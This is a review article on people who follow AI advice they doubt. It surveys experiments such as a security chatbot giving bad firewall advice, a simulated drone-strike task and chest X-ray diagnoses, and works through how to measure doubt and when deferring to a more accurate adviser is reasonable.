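# Following AI Answers Despite Doubting Them

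## What it means to doubt an AI answer and still follow it

People who take advice from AI systems sometimes suspect that an answer is wrong and act on it anyway. Research on human-AI decision-making has mostly studied how often people follow wrong advice for whatever reason, while psychologists have separately studied people who knowingly stick to a bad hunch of their own. Following a doubted answer matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, because spotting a mistake doesn't help if the person goes along with it.

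In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work-from-home laptop with the help of a security chatbot. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice. Its advice on the firewall, the software that decides which network traffic a computer accepts, included opening two ports, which can cause security problems. One participant, who had never configured a firewall and had no internet access to check anything, reported following the instructions and added, "I have little confidence in their correctness." Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from an acquaintance's name and a pet's name.

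Both people followed an AI answer that they believed or suspected was wrong. This report uses "doubted compliance" as a working label for this behavior.

### Noticing, judging and acting

To correct a wrong answer, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, judge that it is an error, and act on that judgment. If any of these steps fails, the person follows bad advice, so the outcome alone does not show which step failed.

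People can miss an error even when the evidence is in plain view. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* discusses software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect from earlier experiments, in which participants opened enough information to tell that the automation was wrong but still made the error. An observer with a log of what they had opened might conclude that they knew the automation was wrong, when they may not have doubted it at all.

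A person can also see a warning sign and draw no conclusion from it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI system that combines several kinds of input, and showed participants when advice based on one input conflicted with advice based on another. These conflicts seem to have given some indication of when the AI was wrong, but showing them did not change people's decisions. Nobody had given participants a reason to treat a conflict as a warning. The study leaves open whether they did not know how to interpret the conflicts or whether the particular pattern was not informative enough.

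People can also notice a problem more faintly. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* reviews research on reasoning puzzles that set logic against what is believable. People take longer and report less confidence on these puzzles than on puzzles without the clash, even when they give the biased answer. They have noticed something, but hesitating falls well short of judging that an answer is wrong. A study that treats slow responses as doubt will therefore count many people who could not have named an error.

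The firewall participant only suspected an error. Another participant in the same study completed the whole sequence by judging the chatbot's password advice to be wrong and deliberately ignoring it. Doubted compliance includes following an answer you merely suspect is wrong as well as one you firmly believe is wrong. These cases should be judged differently, because someone who only suspects an error may still have good reason to defer.

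### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, roughly the expectation that it will help, while reliance is acting on its advice. Everyday speech calls both "trust". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, separates the two because a person may think little of a system and still have to use it. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and an override is giving or carrying out one's own answer in place of the AI's.

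In the laptop study, participants' trust ratings did not always match whether they followed the chatbot's advice. Four participants gave the chatbot very low trust ratings but followed its bad advice, while five gave low ratings and did not follow it. One participant knew that a computer should run only one antivirus program and ignored the advice to install several, yet still rated the chatbot three out of five, apparently because it had answered other questions well. Another participant's rating rose from two to three on the task in which the chatbot recommended switching off the screen lock. Lit and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot's accurate directions for finding the right settings menu. A trust score can therefore change for reasons unrelated to whether the person believes the specific advice.

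A more relevant definition, which Raees and Papangelis take from Schemmer and colleagues, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice "and to act upon that discrimination". This definition combines two abilities, and a person can be able to tell good advice from bad without acting on that judgment.

### Acquiescence

The best evidence that people can recognise an error and still not correct it comes from research that did not involve AI. Many psychologists describe thinking as two processes, a fast one that supplies intuitions and a slow one that checks them. On the usual account, the slow process fixes any mistake it catches. The psychologist Jane Risen disputed that claim in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), starting from superstition, which is common among intelligent and emotionally stable adults. *Believing What You Don't Believe* (Risen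 and Nussbaum, 2015), written for newspaper readers, argues that people can see that a superstitious belief is impossible and still hold it and act on it. Risen uses the term "acquiescence" for recognising that a judgment is wrong and keeping it anyway.

Superstition is a poor test of whether people follow intuitions they know are irrational, because someone who avoids the number 13 may be less sure that the belief is irrational than they admit. Daniel Walco and Risen sought firmer evidence in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2017), using three criteria that Risen had recently proposed. A person must have a faulty intuition, acknowledge that it is irrational, and follow it anyway. They used four tasks in which the best choice could be calculated, so following the faulty intuition meant a worse expected result.

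Walco and Risen (2016) describe three of the tasks in a poster of the same title. The ratio-bias task offered a draw from one of two trays of marbles, with a $3 bonus for drawing red. One tray held 10 red marbles among 100, a 10% chance, and the other held 1 red among 9, an 11% chance. The first tray feels luckier but gives slightly worse odds. In the lottery exchange, participants were told that one of three envelopes held $5, then chose an envelope and wrote their name on it. The experimenter then offered to swap it for both of the others, which raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. The blackjack task used a hand of 13 against a dealer's 4. Players tend to feel that they should take another card in this position, but standing is the better play.

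In each task, the researchers asked people which option felt right or seemed more likely to win, asked separately which option reason recommended, and then let them choose. The important comparison includes only people who answered the question about reason correctly. Among them, the faulty intuition clearly influenced choices in the envelope and blackjack tasks, compared with control versions. The effect was not statistically significant in the marble task, and the researchers describe that result in their poster as only suggestive.

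The football task put participants in the position of a coach who is ahead late in a game and has one attempt left to gain four yards. They could use the attempt or punt, which means kicking the ball to the other team. Participants received figures showing that using the attempt gave the better chance of winning. *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 81 of the 205 people in the experimental condition felt that punting was right but recognised that the numbers favoured using the attempt. More than half of the 81 punted anyway. Across the four tasks, between 30% and just over 50% of participants with faulty intuitions knowingly kept the worse choice. Those percentages exclude everyone who never had the faulty intuition. In the football condition, people who knowingly made the worse choice were about a fifth of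 all 205 participants.

Walco offered two reasons why people may follow an intuition they have identified as false. A compelling intuition may still feel true, and people find ways to treat the case in front of them as an exception to a rule they accept in general.

Acquiescence is not universal. *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* (Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi, 2021) reports four more studies in which people answered each problem three times, with base rates and ratios that varied across problems. In every study, some participants went back to their first intuition after acknowledging the rational answer, but how often they did so depended on features of the task and on how reflective they were.

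Risen developed the idea for people's own intuitions, so applying it to AI advice is an inference. The cases differ in ways that could matter. In the envelope task, the wrong answer comes from the participant's own intuition and feels right, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer comes from outside, and the user's intuition may well support the doubt. Walco and Risen's participants also had the arithmetic in front of them and could be certain of their error, while the firewall participant had only a bad feeling. The narrower point still applies to AI advice, because detecting an error and correcting it are separate steps, and the first does not automatically lead to the second. Only experiments with AI advice can show how often people fail to correct the errors they detect in it.

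### Splitting the overreliance rate

Since people can follow wrong advice with or without doubting it, the share of wrong answers they follow is a sum of two parts:

$P(\text{follow}) = P(\text{no doubt}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{no doubt}) + P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{doubt})$

The vertical bar means "given". As an invented example, suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers and people doubt 40 of them. Of the 60 they don't doubt, they follow 55. They don't follow the other five for reasons unrelated to doubt; one person in the laptop study, for example, would have carried out the bad advice but misread the directions. Of the 40 they doubt, they follow 16. In total they follow 55 + 16 = 71 wrong answers, of which the 16 are doubted compliance.

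Two remedies would reduce the 71. One helps people notice more errors, for example through training or a warning. The other makes people more willing to act on the doubts they already have, without changing how many errors they notice. The table, whose numbers are also invented, compares both remedies with the starting point and adds a fourth case.

| Case | Wrong answers doubted | Followed without doubt | Followed despite doubt | Total followed |
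|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 55 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 71 |
| More noticing | 60 | about 37 of 40 | 24 of 60 | about 61 |
| More acting on doubt | 40 | 55 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 63 |
| Different mix, same total | 70 | 29 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 71 |

When people notice more errors, they follow fewer wrong answers overall, but the number they follow despite doubting them rises from 16 to 24 because there are more doubts to disregard. The calculation also assumes that new doubts lead to action as often as the old ones did, which is optimistic if a warning label mostly produces weak doubts. Even if nobody followed an answer they doubted, people would still follow the 55 wrong answers they didn't doubt.

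The last row shows why the rate of following wrong advice cannot, on its own, show how often people followed advice they doubted. The total is again 71, but most of it now comes from people who suspected the error, so a designer who added more warnings would be addressing the wrong problem. The laptop study's rate has the same limitation. Participants used bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 tasks where it was given, and that figure combines people who found the advice sensible with people who thought it dubious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Under that scheme, a maze-solving study that recorded only whether people accepted a wrong prediction counts only as a measure of reliance.

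More refined statistics run into the same difficulty. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as

$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the answer the person would have given alone. In words, it is how often the person sides with the AI when the two disagree. They then split the payoff that a person loses, compared with an ideal chooser, into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall. To find the rest, they imagine someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the real person did but picks the best occasions for it. Whatever the real person loses against that benchmark is discrimination loss, the cost of siding with the AI on the wrong occasions.

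This is more informative than a single rate, because two people can defer equally often but differ greatly in when they do it. But Guo and colleagues compute both losses from final decisions, so someone who knew the AI was wrong on a given case but followed it anyway adds to discrimination loss just as someone who could not tell does, even though only the second person failed to discriminate.

### How researchers measure doubt

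A person's final decision does not show what they believed, so researchers need a second observation. The most common source is an answer-first design, in which the person commits to an answer, sees the AI's, and may then revise their own. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that a person who starts with the right answer but switches after receiving wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, while one who keeps the right answer despite that advice has shown correct self-reliance. When the person's first answer already matches the AI's, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

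The design of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) establishes that participants disagreed with an AI assistant, which is weaker than doubting it. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each before answering again. In a trial run of the questions on 90 students, average accuracy was 47% with two options to choose from, no better than guessing. Someone who switched answers may therefore have been giving up a guess rather than a conviction. When participants got no feedback, they still switched to the assistant's answer 48% of the time in the fifth conversation, after it had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier ones. Some of them were presumably persuaded, while others may have kept their doubts and given in, perhaps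 from normative pressure, the pull towards agreement that comes from discomfort at dissenting. The study can't distinguish these cases from the recorded answers, which would be the same in both.

Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence before and after each conversation, which helps distinguish persuasion from compliance. Someone who switches answers and then reports high confidence was probably persuaded, but someone who reports low confidence might be complying despite doubt or might just find the question hard. Asking people how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong would be more informative than asking how sure they are of their own.

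Any such rating can also change what it measures. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, showed people two squares of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which had more dots. Accuracy was 79.2% when people only chose a side, 71.3% when they had to express their confidence in the same click, and 79.8% when they rated it after choosing. That favours asking afterwards, but an answer-first experiment asks for a rating before people see the advice and decide whether to follow it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), an earlier review by the same two psychologists, describes an experiment in which rating their confidence improved the reasoning scores of self-assured people and lowered those of people with little faith in their reasoning. If ratings bring such beliefs to mind, they could plausibly also change who is willing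 to override an AI.

Interviews and questionnaires after the task avoid interrupting it but rely on memory. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* notes that people may add to, omit or alter their earlier thoughts when they report them later. Someone who has just learned that the advice was bad also has good reason to remember being suspicious. Lit and colleagues guarded against that by collecting ratings and comments after each task and revealing the deception only at the end. However, when a participant rated trust at three out of five, the researchers decided whether to count it as trust or distrust partly by what the participant had done. For those cases, the measure of doubt is not independent of the behaviour it should help to explain.

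Asking participants to think aloud captures their thoughts as they occur. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians making diagnoses, lists the method's drawbacks: people can voice only the thoughts they attend to, talking may compete with the task, and they may try to sound more careful than they are because a researcher is listening. Talking probably interferes little with the task. Double and Birney summarise a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that voicing thoughts left performance unchanged, while having to explain them improved it. An experimenter who wants to detect doubt should therefore keep participants talking but avoid asking whether the AI might be wrong, since the question could create the doubt.

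Instead of relying on reports, some researchers show that people could have done the task unaided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who had access to usually wrong AI advice with people who had none. Without a reward for accuracy, those with AI access answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. This is strong evidence that the advice displaced knowledge, but it does not show that anyone consulted that knowledge while looking at the AI's answer. They may have adopted the answer with little or no scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, and so never doubted it. The method also misses people like the firewall participant, who doubted the instructions but could not have done the job alone.

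## Experiments in which people followed advice they doubted

Few experiments on AI advice record both what people think of the advice and what they do with it. The three that come closest to showing people following advice they doubt involve a simulated drone strike, a game played for money and a set of chest X-rays. Each relies on a different sign of doubt: low confidence, a contrary opinion, or a poor rating for the advice.

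### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time, for about two thirds of a second each. Every photograph was marked with either a checkmark, meaning enemies, or a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose and rated their confidence again. After another comment from the robot, they decided whether to fire a missile.

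The robot could not process images. It agreed with the participant on half the flights and disagreed on the other half, whatever the right answer was. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never learned whether their choices were correct, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does before the flights began.

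In the first experiment, 135 participants recruited at a university worked with a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3% of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people worked online with one of three on-screen robots and reversed their identification 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. This rate varied little with the robot's appearance, from 65.1% for a machine that answered only by text box to 68.9% for a similar machine that talked. When a robot agreed, participants in both experiments kept their answer about 98% of the time.

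Switching lowered accuracy because participants were fairly good at the task and the robot's disagreement was unrelated to whether they were right. In the first experiment, their initial identifications were 72.1% accurate, and accuracy fell to 53.8% on flights where the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. UC Merced's news report on the study (2024) rounds this to a fall from about 70% to about 50% in participants' final choices, which makes the drop sound more general than it was. On flights where the robot agreed, people almost always kept their first answer and so lost no accuracy. Across all 12 flights, accuracy in the first experiment therefore fell by closer to nine percentage points than 18.

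Holbrook and colleagues infer from the confidence ratings that participants who switched to the robot's answer were still unsure that it was right. In the first experiment, these participants' confidence was 48.9 out of 100 before they switched and 48.4 afterwards. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started at about 66. Someone who believed that the robot had caught a mistake should have become more confident after switching, much as people did when the robot agreed with them, which raised their confidence by about 16 points. In the second experiment, the switchers' confidence did rise, but only from 50.0 to 54.0.

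A confidence rating may also stay flat because the person could not remember the symbol. With only two possible answers, that person would be about equally unsure of both, so switching to the robot's answer would not change their confidence. They would doubt the robot's answer only as they doubted any answer, and taking a second opinion when they had nothing better to go on would hardly count as ignoring a doubt.

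Participants also seem to have thought well of the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves switched more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people switched because they trusted the robot's competence, and perhaps also because they wanted to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the last flight, when the robot had already contradicted each of them six times. Someone who had switched most of those times may have rated the robot highly to make sense of having switched.

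The decision to fire is a better test because it separates what participants said they believed from what they did. A participant who still said "enemy" after the robot disagreed, but then withdrew, would have acted on the robot's answer while stating their own. In the first experiment, when the robot disagreed, participants acted against their initial identification in 61.9% of cases but changed the identification in only 58.3%. So in at least 3.6% of cases, participants kept their stated belief and acted against it. Some of them may have been reluctant to kill, since participants gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one. In the second experiment, participants acted against their initial identification slightly less often (66.7%) than they changed it (67.3%).

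### A money game with one piece of advice

Participants in the drone task often had little more than a guess of their own. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) studied people who had reasons for their own view, and paid them according to how they played. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which is very close to following advice they doubted.

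*Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, describes their design. They adapted the trust game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics.

1. The experimenters pair two players at random and change the pairs every round.
2. The first player has a sum of money and either keeps it or hands all of it to the second player.
3. If the first player hands the money over, the experimenters triple it.
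4. The second player either keeps the tripled sum or returns half.
5. In one round, which the experimenters fix in advance, the first player also receives advice on what to do. It draws on the second player's earlier decisions and carries a label naming either an expert or an AI as its source.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first player starts with $10. Keeping it yields $10 for certain. Handing it over turns it into $30, of which $15 comes back if the partner shares and nothing if the partner doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that the partner shares, handing the money over pays better on average when

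$15p > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$

The first player therefore has good reason to trust a partner who shared in nine of the last ten rounds, but not one who shared in only two. If the AI advises the first player to withhold money from the generous partner or to trust the selfish one, its advice contradicts the partner's record.

In the example, one player's reliance on the AI can also hurt the other player. If the first player wrongly keeps the $10, the generous partner loses the $15 they would have kept after sharing, and the two players end up with $10 between them instead of $30. Klingbeil and colleagues report that following the AI often led to inefficient outcomes for the person who received the advice and undesired effects on third parties.

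To find out what participants themselves thought, Schreck and colleagues planned to ask players for their own intuitions and to look at a control group that saw the same histories without any advice. The control group is useful because a player who has just followed the AI might wrongly remember having agreed with it all along. They also chose to give the advice only once, so that players would have no experience that could teach them the adviser was more reliable than they were.

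Even so, a player who acts against their own assessment may have stopped believing it. Schreck and colleagues chose this game partly because players can't know what their partner will do next, and decisions outside the laboratory seldom have a clear right answer either. The AI based its advice on the partner's past decisions and didn't know their intentions, but a player could still think it was better at reading the pattern. Someone who thinks "I would have trusted this person, but the AI probably sees something I don't" has revised their opinion and is no longer acting against it. Recording players' intuitions before the advice arrives cannot rule this out. The game provides better evidence than the drone task that people held a contrary view, but it is less certain that they still held it when they chose.

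The effect of the AI label may also be fragile. Voorter's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, used a simplified version of the game with 71 participants, almost all aged 18 to 24. They saw a summary of a partner's last three moves and advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or another participant. They followed both kinds of advice equally often, a little over 40% of the time. Voorter had calculated that the study needed 104 participants, so the null result doesn't overturn the original finding. The study also provides little evidence about doubt, because Voorter asked participants only once, after the last round, how useful they had found each source's advice.

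### Physicians who marked the advice down and used it

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports the older X-ray experiment, which recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a short clinical history, a set of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The experiment therefore tested how physicians respond to advice labeled as coming from an AI, and it predates the chatbots that most people now consult.

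For each case, the physicians answered four questions about the advice on a scale from 1 to 7: whether they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. They then accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a small change, or rejected it and gave their own.

Both groups evidently noticed something, since they rated the wrong advice lower than the right advice, the radiologists by about one point and the other physicians by about 0.4. Yet 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in both cases, while only 28.3% and 17.3%, respectively, rejected it in both. The rest accepted it once, so radiologists accepted about half of all the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

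Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", which suggests a lasting trait, but two cases are too few to show one. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would have accepted both by luck, only slightly below the observed 27.5%. The result fits the view that most physicians can be misled on some cases at least as well as the view that a gullible minority always follows the advice.

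The evidence that physicians doubted the advice comes from their ratings of it and their confidence in their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues report that physicians often relied on inaccurate advice but "felt less confident about it", and they suggest that a tool that displayed its uncertainty could help where physicians "already have some doubt". Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

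These are differences between averages, and the physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis, who presumably rated it worst, could account for much of the gap in ratings between right and wrong advice. The lower confidence could also reflect the difficulty of the case. A difficult X-ray makes physicians less sure of any diagnosis and more tempted to accept a ready-made answer, so they could follow advice with low confidence without doubting the advice in particular. Physicians also did not commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so it is unclear how many would have got the case right alone. The researchers told participants that all eight cases and the closing survey would take 10 to 15 minutes, which may have encouraged haste.

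Later medical research shows a similar combination of doubt and compliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse. In some of the studies, it also lowered users' trust in the system or their confidence in their own decisions. The same groups of clinicians thus had doubts and followed wrong advice. Showing that they did both in the same decisions would require analysing only the cases in which they followed the wrong advice.

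### Following wrong advice without doubting it

People can follow wrong advice just as often when they don't doubt it as when they do. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and their language model got almost all of the questions wrong.

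In one experiment with 310 people, participants withheld an answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments that offered no reward for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. These three comparisons come from different sets of participants.

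Even without the AI, people in the confidence experiment withheld only 17% of their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged people to guess. Someone who writes "I don't know" will usually report low confidence, which lowers the average for the group without AI, but this can't explain much of the gap between the groups. If every non-answer had been given a confidence of zero, average confidence in the answers people did give without the AI would still have been only about 36.

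Holbrook's switchers adopted the robot's answer, but their confidence stayed at about 50. The film-quiz participants' confidence averaged 76 after advice that was nearly always wrong, so on average they don't seem to have been suppressing doubts. Shaw and Nave also found lower accuracy and higher confidence when an AI erred. Because 76 is an average, a minority may still have copied answers they doubted. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know why people stopped withholding answers, but suggest that having a ready answer may make committing to one seem easier. In a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, a person might well submit the AI's guess without believing it.

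Physicians showed a similar lack of doubt in a task that gave them the evidence to correct the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

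In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the drug raised everyone's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of those labelled low-sensitivity. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the high-sensitivity patients and 51 for the low-sensitivity patients. The correct answer was 50 for both. The physicians were almost exactly right about the low-sensitivity patients, but had withheld the drug from nearly half of them.

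In the second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians' choices made the error hard to see. Discovering that a drug is useless requires comparing patients who received it with patients who didn't, but physicians who followed the label left few highly sensitive patients untreated, on average six or seven out of 30 in the second experiment. They mostly saw patients take the drug and get better. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have led physicians to accept the label, and that the physicians then used the drug mainly where they expected it to work, which limited what they could learn.

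The physicians were not asked about each patient whether they doubted the label, but their final judgments of the drug followed it, so on average they seem to have believed what they acted on. In the first experiment, they also rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, though that rating did not predict how they treated patients. Vinas and colleagues caution against applying the result directly to hospitals, where a doctor knows far more about a patient than a label and an outcome. With that extra information, doctors might have doubted the AI more often, but the experiment cannot show whether they would then have overruled it.

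### Why there is no single rate

These experiments measured how often people switched answers or followed advice, but not how often they did so while doubting the advice. The rates vary widely between studies. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people answering general-knowledge questions reversed their choice 58.3% of the time when it conflicted with advice said to come from a language model. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people making visual judgments reversed 29.5% of the choices that another person or a computer algorithm contradicted. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) separately reports cases in which participants began with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Participants who had used AI before gave up the right answer in 32.3% of these cases, and those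 who had not did so in 40.2%.

Specialists can be far more stubborn. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases and gave it up in the other 14% or so. But they weren't especially good at spotting bad advice, since they also ignored the AI in about 90% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong.

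| Experiment | Task | Cases counted | Share who went over to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | Remembering a symbol | All disagreements | 58.3% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | Remembering a symbol | All disagreements | 67.3% |
| *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* | General knowledge | All disagreements | 58.3% |
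| *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* | Visual judgment | All disagreements, human or algorithm | 29.5% |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Decisions with AI suggestions | Person right, AI wrong | 32.3% or 40.2% |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Dermatologists' decisions | Person right, AI wrong | 14.4% |

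The rates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. "All disagreements" includes cases where the advice was right and switching helped. In the general-knowledge experiment, the advice was correct 62.5% of the time and participants' first answers 62.7% of the time. Participants switched in more than half of the conflicts, and their accuracy barely changed. People switched at the same rate in the first drone experiment, where switching greatly reduced accuracy.

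How often people follow advice they doubt also depends on the situation. Jones and colleagues found that people gave way to their consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people judge whether two photographs showed the same face. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, they looked at it in about 27% of trials. They agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared by default. People who ask for advice are probably unsure already, so agreement rates for requested and unrequested advice reflect different states of mind.

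Even within a single experiment, the rate of doubted compliance depends on how low confidence must be to count as doubt. In the first drone experiment, participants switched in 58.3% of disagreements, and those who switched ended with an average confidence of 48.4 and a standard deviation of 22.3. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 53% of switches ended with confidence below 50. Counting those as doubted gives a rate of about 31% of all disagreements ($0.583 \times 0.53$). If only ratings below 25 count, about 15% of switches qualify and the rate drops to about 9%. Both cut-offs are defensible, but neither identifies people who believed that the robot was wrong.

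There is fairly good evidence that people take an AI's answer even when they are unsure of it. This appears to be common when the task is hard and people have no way to check. There is much less evidence about people who firmly believe the AI is wrong. Klingbeil's game comes closest to testing this, but its players could not be certain of their own view. Liel and Zalmanson reduced that uncertainty by using tasks easy enough for people to see the AI's mistake. Researchers could ask people directly whether they thought the AI was wrong, but the resulting rate would apply only to that task and those people. The drone pilots and the film-quiz participants both readily followed bad advice, for example, but only the pilots seem to have had many doubts about it.

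## When deferring despite doubt is reasonable

Following an answer you doubt can be reasonable, because an answer from an adviser who is usually right is evidence, just as your doubt is. Someone who overrides a good adviser whenever they have doubts will reject correct advice along with the bad, and may be wrong more often than someone who ignores their doubts.

### What a disagreement implies

Take a question with two possible answers. A person gets such questions right with probability $p$ and an AI with probability $a$. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is right tells you nothing about the other. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the person is right and the AI wrong is $p(1-a)$, and the chance of the reverse is $a(1-p)$, so

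$P(\text{I am right} \mid \text{we disagree}) = \dfrac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + a(1-p)}$

If the person is 70% sure before seeing the AI's answer, and is right 70% of the time when they feel that sure, then $p = 0.70$. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the formula gives $0.105 / (0.105 + 0.255) = 0.29$. The person now has only a 29% chance of being right, so they should defer even if they still can't find anything wrong with their own reasoning.

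Because $p(1-a) - a(1-p) = p - a$, the person is more likely than the AI to be right only when $p$ is greater than $a$. Someone who was 90% sure would still have a 61% chance of being right and should keep their answer.

When a person and an AI disagree, which one is more likely to be right depends on the task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of more than 41,000 human decisions. In one, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, a person who disagreed with the AI would have a 13% chance of being right. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so under the same assumption a person who disagreed would have a 58% chance of being right.

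The weak point of this defence is that people often don't know $a$. The drone pilots, for example, should have ignored the robot but had no way of knowing that.

### When a doubt should win

The calculation changes if the person notices a specific sign of error, such as a misread number. In the example, the AI is $0.255 / 0.105 = 2.4$ times as likely to be right as the person. To reverse that, the sign must be more than 2.4 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

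Suppose, for illustration, that the person feels vaguely uneasy in 60% of disagreements where the AI is wrong and 40% of those where it is right. Feeling uneasy then multiplies their odds of being right by 1.5, which raises their chance from 29% to only 38%. A misread number might turn up in 30% of disagreements where the AI is wrong but only 5% of those where it is right. Finding one multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the chance from 29% to 71%. The sign has to be new information, because $p$ already includes the reasons that made the person 70% sure in the first place.

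People and AI systems find many of the same cases hard, so their errors are seldom fully independent. Suppose that in the example the person and the AI are wrong together five percentage points more often than independence implies, and right together five points more often. They now disagree on 26% of questions instead of 36%, and the person is right in only 21% of those disagreements. So when the AI is more accurate, correlated errors strengthen the case for deferring. They also make agreement less reassuring, because when both give the same answer, it is now wrong 13% of the time instead of 7%.

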